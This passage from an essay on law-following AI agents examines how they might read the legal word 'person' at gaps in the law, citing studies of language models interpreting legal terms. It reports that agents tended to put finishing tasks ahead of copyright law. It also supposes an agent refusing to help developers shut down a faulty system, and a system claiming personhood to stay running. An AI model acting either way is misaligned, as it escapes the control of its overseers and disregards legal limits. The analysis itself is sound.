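Cases where the law is silent are harder, because no rule selects an answer. Section 8 of Title 1 of the U.S. Code, for example, does not settle how many human cells would make a piglet human. Silence also differs from exclusion. Idaho has denied personhood to AI systems, whereas a statute that uses "person" without mentioning them may only show that its drafters never thought of them. An agent that reads every silence as permission would treat both statutes the same way. A decent human employee who found no law on a strange new creature would probably hesitate before destroying it. An agent that learns only from law may not hesitate, because the law does not require it to.

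The most serious problem is that legal definitions can change. Kolt and colleagues see an advantage in law-following agents updating automatically when a legislature amends the law. But every agent would also follow a bad amendment as soon as it took effect. When a government strips a group of legal protection today, it needs clerks, police officers and doctors to cooperate, and some of them refuse.

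The survey states that a well-designed AI system should not comply with laws that support genocide or slavery. It adds that an agent free to choose which laws to obey could undermine the rule of law, and suggests international human rights as a possible limit. That limit works well for human beings, but it does not protect an elephant or an AI system that turned out to be able to suffer.

Judges could also have this power. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a single trial judge changing how every law-following agent reads a statute, and suggest sending such disputes to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country. Developers may have even more influence. Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* that private interests shape language models and make them unreliable guides to what words mean. A developer that retrained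 its model could narrow the word "person" for millions of users without a vote or a published judgment. Kolt adds that AI agents may increasingly help to write and interpret law, so they could influence the definitions meant to restrain them.

### Whether changing meanings are a fault

There is a good case for the law giving "person" several meanings. Dewey held that the word means whatever the law makes it mean, and if he was right, statutes need not all use it the same way. Naffine's three conceptions of the person suit different areas of law. A single definition that included companies would let them claim "personal privacy", which the Supreme Court refused them in *FCC v. AT&T*, while one that excluded them would stop anyone from suing a company for an unpaid bill. Germany sets one threshold of birth for homicide and another for property, and each makes sense for its purpose.

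On this view, "person" is no harder for an agent to apply than "resident", which can mean one thing for tax and another for voting. The agent should ask whether a particular statute treats an entity as a person for the purpose at hand, rather than whether the entity is a person in general.

The objection to choosing a meaning by the law's purpose is that the purpose does not always give a clear answer. The Supreme Court split five to four in *Rowland*, and New York's courts gave several different reasons for refusing habeas corpus to chimpanzees and elephants. If experienced judges cannot agree which meaning a purpose requires, an AI agent that makes thousands of decisions a day will sometimes choose the meaning that suits its task.

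The first view is more convincing as an account of law, which has courts to deal with the disputed cases. But it does not make the instruction in the worked example, "Harm no person", any clearer. That instruction comes from a developer, not a statute, so it lacks the neighbouring sections and legislative purpose that lawyers use to decide which meaning of a word applies. A better instruction would list what the agent must protect, and from what, as cruelty laws do for animals.

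### How well language models read legal words

The defence of changing meanings assumes that an agent can tell which meaning applies. Judges have started asking language models for help with similar questions. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes how Judge Kevin Newsom, of a federal appeals court, used ChatGPT to explore the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" and "physically restrained". The landscaping dispute was about insurance for an in-ground trampoline. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that he disclosed his use of ChatGPT. Supporters of the practice argue that a model trained on huge amounts of text reflects common usage better than a judge with a dictionary.

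Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested this claim on insurance contracts, which raise problems of meaning similar to those in statutes. They used 138 short scenarios in which coverage of a policyholder's loss depends on a disputed word. More than 1,300 English speakers in the United States had already judged whether the policies covered these losses. The researchers put each scenario to 15 models in nine wordings. Some just reversed "yes or no" to "no or yes", while others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed that the policy covered the loss.

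At least one rewording of the question changed the result in 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. Three models gave the same answer to all 138 scenarios when asked the basic yes-or-no question, so they were probably not responding to the facts. The best model, GPT-4, matched the human majority 83% of the time, even after the researchers used the human answers to set the dividing line between its yes and no. Always answering "covered" would have matched it 61% of the time.

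The figure of 2,061 overstates how inconsistent the models were, because a single odd answer out of nine counts as a failure. One of the wordings asks whether the model disagrees that a person is *not* covered, which confuses people too. GPT-4 gave the same result for at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 scenarios. The models are old and mostly small, and the researchers deliberately chose ones with little training beyond the basic stages. Current models are far more capable, so the study is better evidence about how to test a model than about what today's agents can do. It shows why a developer should vary the wording, since a user who wants a particular answer can keep rephrasing the question until the model gives it.

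A more recent test, in Ringe's *Classifying Interpretive Canons at the Sentence Level* (2026), is closer to what an agent needs to interpret the word "person". Four models had to identify the methods of interpretation that Germany's Federal Constitutional Court used in individual sentences of its decisions. Their average scores ranged from 70.4 to 79.2 out of 100, on a measure that penalises both missed examples and false alarms. They were usually best at recognising arguments from grammar and worst at recognising *systematic* arguments, which read a provision in the light of the law around it. Souter's argument in *Rowland* was largely systematic, since he worked out the meaning of "person" from the words near it. Making such an argument is a different task from recognising one in someone else's judgment, but the models' difficulty with recognition is a reason to test whether they can make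 one.

Models may also handle precedent differently from judges. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) tested GPT-4o on a simulated war-crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. Versions of the appeal differed in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but sympathy did not. An agent like this would have followed the earlier chimpanzee rulings in Happy's case, as the trial judge regretfully did.

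None of this gives a correct reading to compare with the model's. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) points out that scholars have no agreed way to judge the accuracy of an interpretation, even for contracts, where most accept that the aim is to find what the parties intended. Most tests therefore compare a model with a majority of ordinary people or with judges' written opinions. The majority would be a poor guide to "person", since many people would say that a company is not a person, while American statutes usually treat it as one. Engel and McAdams (2024), who tested ChatGPT on statutory terms, thought that a spread of answers was more useful evidence than the single best one. A spread also suits this problem better, because a wide one could show an agent that a case is doubtful.

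Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) conclude in *Generative Misinterpretation* that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers. An agent is riskier than a judge's assistant because it may act on its reading of a law before anyone checks it. It may also understand a law and break it anyway. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) tested AI agents against US copyright law and found that they tended to put finishing the task ahead of legal limits. Researchers are building similar tests for other areas, such as *ScrapeBench* (2026) for agents that collect data from websites.

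### What an agent could do at a gap

No matter how well an agent reads the law, it will sometimes find no answer there. It could then follow the nearest existing rule, reason from the law's purpose, protect the being whose status is in doubt by default, or refer the case to people.

Applying the nearest rule is predictable and keeps an agent from making up its own law, but the result can be badly wrong. Read literally, the nearest definition of a live birth would have excluded Mary, the weaker of the conjoined twins. Lord Justice Ward avoided this result by asking what the definition was for.

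Reasoning from purpose worked well there because the purpose was narrow. It is riskier when a law has several purposes. An agent that focused on organ donation's purpose of saving lives might have declared Baby Theresa dead, giving too little weight to the expert disagreement that led Florida's Supreme Court to decline to do so.

O'Keefe and colleagues discuss a compromise in which the agent predicts how a court would rule. The prediction would have to exclude improper influences, so that an agent could not treat an action as legal because it expected to bribe the judge or hide the evidence. This approach keeps the final decision with human judges, but it offers little guidance when no court is likely to hear the case. It would also make agents conservative. Until Hawaii's Supreme Court rules on the two elephants there, the safest prediction is that their petitioners will lose, because petitioners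 for elephants have lost everywhere else in the United States.

Protecting by default avoids the worst mistake, which is to destroy something that turns out to matter. But it gives no answer when two protected beings are in conflict, as Jodie and Mary were. It could also be dangerous when the being whose status is in doubt is an AI system. An agent that protected every system that might be a person could refuse to help its developers shut down a faulty one, and a system that wanted to stay running would have a reason to claim to be a person. Pausing a system and keeping a copy would be a better default than deleting it or leaving it on.

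An AI could refer the case to people, as the hospital in Manchester did with the twins. This is slow, and Theresa died before her parents' appeal was over. It also matters who is asked. If a laboratory's AI agent asks the laboratory whether it may kill a piglet with a largely human brain, whoever answers will have an interest in the experiment. A representative with no stake in the dispute, which was the Privy Council's solution for the Hindu idol, would suit the piglet too.

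A reasonable policy would combine these options according to whether the decision can be undone. For a reversible decision, such as recording a river as the owner of a bank account, the nearest rule is good enough, since someone can correct the entry later. Before an irreversible one, such as switching off a ventilator, the agent should leave things as they are and refer the case to somebody independent. This would still leave hard cases in which waiting also has irreversible effects, as with Jodie, who would have died if the doctors had waited too long.
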